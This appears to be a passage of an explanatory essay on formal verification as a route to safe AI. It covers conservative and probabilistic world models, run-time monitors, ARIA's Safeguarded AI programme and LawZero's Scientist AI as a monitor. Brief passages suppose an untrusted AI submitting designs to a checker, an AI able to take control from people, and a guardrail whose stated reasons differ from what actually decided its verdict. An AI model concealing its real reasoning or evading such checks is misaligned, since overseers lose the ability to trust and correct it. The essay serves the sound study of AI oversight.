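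Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a broader case in the 2023 paper "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI". Their examples include machines that provably can't synthesize certain pathogens and AI chips with a provable off-switch. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the idea, Omohundro describes a pattern he considers hugely important, in which an untrusted AI submits a design with a proof that the design meets a stated goal, and a trusted checker tests the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration. An automated method extracted Python code from a neural network that had learned to add, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety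 bounds.

### The van on ice

On an icy road the van may brake at only 1 metre per second squared. From 20 metres per second it then needs 200 metres to stop, though the proof is still correct. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* applies this point, which Fetzer made about programs and machines, to AI safety.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that programming faults account for about a fifth of the failure risk. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

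Biology is a harder case. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

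Dickson also doubts that a proof about a machine is as easy to check as a proof in mathematics. Anyone can check a Lean file by running a kernel on it, but the buyer of a DNA synthesizer can't easily confirm that the machine matches the one described in the proof and has no manufacturing defect or hidden back door.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, in the Standard Model and general relativity. A commenter answers that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the details, and that engineers rely on measurements to fill such gaps. Both may be right, because complete laws would make a verified model of a cell possible in principle, but nobody can do the calculation.

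The essay treats biology more fairly than it treats the proposals. Another commenter points out that Tegmark and Omohundro asked for machines that can't make certain known pathogens, a much narrower requirement than proving any DNA sequence harmless. A synthesizer could compare each order with a list of those pathogens. This narrower guarantee is easier to obtain, but it protects against less because the list would miss a new pathogen.

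### How far the replies go

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection and suggest several ways to deal with an imperfect model.

**Conservative models** allow for more than one possibility. If the braking rate could be anywhere from 1 to 8, the verifier requires a proof for every value in that range, which limits the van to about 7 metres per second even on dry days. Similarly, a model can allow a pedestrian to step in any direction at up to some maximum speed. The van has to be safe in every case, so nobody has to predict what the pedestrian will do. If the model allows for too many possibilities, the verifier will reject every useful action.

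**Probabilistic bounds** allow the model to be wrong sometimes. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence from testing alone takes about 300,000 independent test steps without an error, under the conditions that the system will later face. The proof's guarantee therefore depends on ε, which only observations can establish.

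**Run-time monitoring** compares incoming observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. It can catch errors that nobody listed in advance, but it needs time to work. If the van detects the ice only when its wheels slip at 20 metres per second, it cannot stop within 25 metres. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version of it that software can verify, so they can detect and correct departures from a specification. The paper presents this as a vision, though it cites work in which researchers measured the gap between a learned model and the system it represents.

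Narrow engineered systems avoid much of the problem. A van that runs only inside a heated warehouse will not meet ice, and somebody can be responsible for keeping the floor dry. Omohundro similarly argues that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, starting with software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. One of his critics accepts that a program's own behaviour can be verified, but says its effects on other systems cannot. Proving that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require including that server in the model.

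Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more ambitiously, that an AI able to take control from people would have to plan reliably in the real world, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. But a model that lets an AI find one plan that works may not be accurate enough for a verifier to rule out every harmful one. The model may also consist of numbers that no auditor can interpret.

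### Where the programmes stand

LawZero's safety case is still theoretical. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. On 27 July LawZero (2026) reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed the course of *Safeguarded AI*, its £59 million programme and the most direct attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 paper. It originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through a verified "gatekeeper".

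In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said he had stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, and is due to end in late 2027.

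ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world had failed. The change moves the programme's first demonstrations to software, where the model can be nearly exact and formal methods have a good record. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

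Several startups also want AI to verify ordinary software in Lean. Clark Barrett, another co-author of the 2024 paper, helps run one of them, &Truth. Metz writes in The New York Times that this is difficult because someone first has to specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that users and attackers will do.

These developments partly confirm Dickson's forecast that AI would help with proving but not, in the near term, with modelling or specification. AI has since improved at proofs far faster than most people expected, but Krippendorf and colleagues still find it less reliable at choosing definitions.

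### What a theory adds to a prediction

Suppose one AI system gives the van a safe speed for each stretch of road, and another gives the stopping-distance formula v²/(2b) and a value for b. Even if they agree on every road tested so far, the formula is more useful because an engineer can derive it from the laws of motion and see that b depends on the grip of the tyres. The engineer can then test it on ice before sending out the van. An engineer with only the list of speeds would have to think of ice without that clue.

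Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with relying on tests alone. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. A theory that leaves out how other drivers react would fail too, but a critic could notice the omission by reading the theory.

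*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works on AI systems that plan with an internal model and concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Errors can enter through the observations, the memory, the planning or the execution, and can persist when the system learns from the results. Even a rare error can matter a lot, because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome and so tends to find the cases in which the model is too optimistic.

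Civil engineering is the best precedent for relying on explicit theories. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But this is better evidence for theories than for proofs, because engineers used approximate models with safety margins and learned from collapses, without machine-checked proofs.

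### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A theory that an AI system writes down may not describe how the system reached its answer. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code published with it contain different arguments. This often doesn't matter for a theory about the world. The reliability of the stopping-distance formula depends on its derivation and tests, whether the AI derived it, remembered it or guessed it.

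If people treat an AI's stated theory as evidence about the AI itself, it matters a great deal whether that theory produced the AI's output. A guardrail could give a sensible explanation for approving an action while some other process in the network determined the verdict. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by making the Explainer's statements part of the calculation and penalizing explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. They admit that the network could still have beliefs it can't put into words, and they rely on the C × R argument to make a harmful pattern of such beliefs unlikely. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, in which case the user gets a prediction with no explanation.

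Some knowledge may not fit into a readable theory. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates this with a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognize their own mother. A method that turns an AI's knowledge into verified code would lose whatever doesn't translate. This loss can make the resulting program safer, because the program can do less. The same document notes that guarantees may cover only some modules of a system, so people must watch the rest.

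Long world models are also hard to audit. People can rely on Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading all 13 million lines, because the theorem itself is short. A world model has no equivalent short part. Every equation and number in a model of a power grid is an assumption about the grid, so an auditor who skips a page misses some of those assumptions. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and the programme is funding tools that help people review them by looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

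### False authority

A formal check can make a weak claim look strong. In its announcement, LawZero says that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and one of its directors calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring other AI systems. The announcement also says that the argument rests on assumptions and is no absolute guarantee, but a hurried reader may remember only the theorem. The theorem is sound, but nearly all the uncertainty is in C and R, and checking the proof in Lean would not reduce it.

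The risk is greatest where formal methods fit badly. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker supports verified software but considers a formal treatment of biology far beyond the state of the art, partly because scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. An AI system could still produce a formal model of a cell, and Lean would accept any theorem proved from it, whether or not real cells behave that way.

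ARIA's own plans show how this could happen with good intentions. Ammann wants to extend formal tools to models of epidemics, climate and the economy, and suggests that the goal for these models may have to shift from correctness to consistency. That is sensible because checking an epidemic model for consistency can reveal that two of its parts use different infection rates. But the model would pass if both parts used the same wrong rate, and a health minister told that the model has been formally verified may not think to ask where the rate came from.
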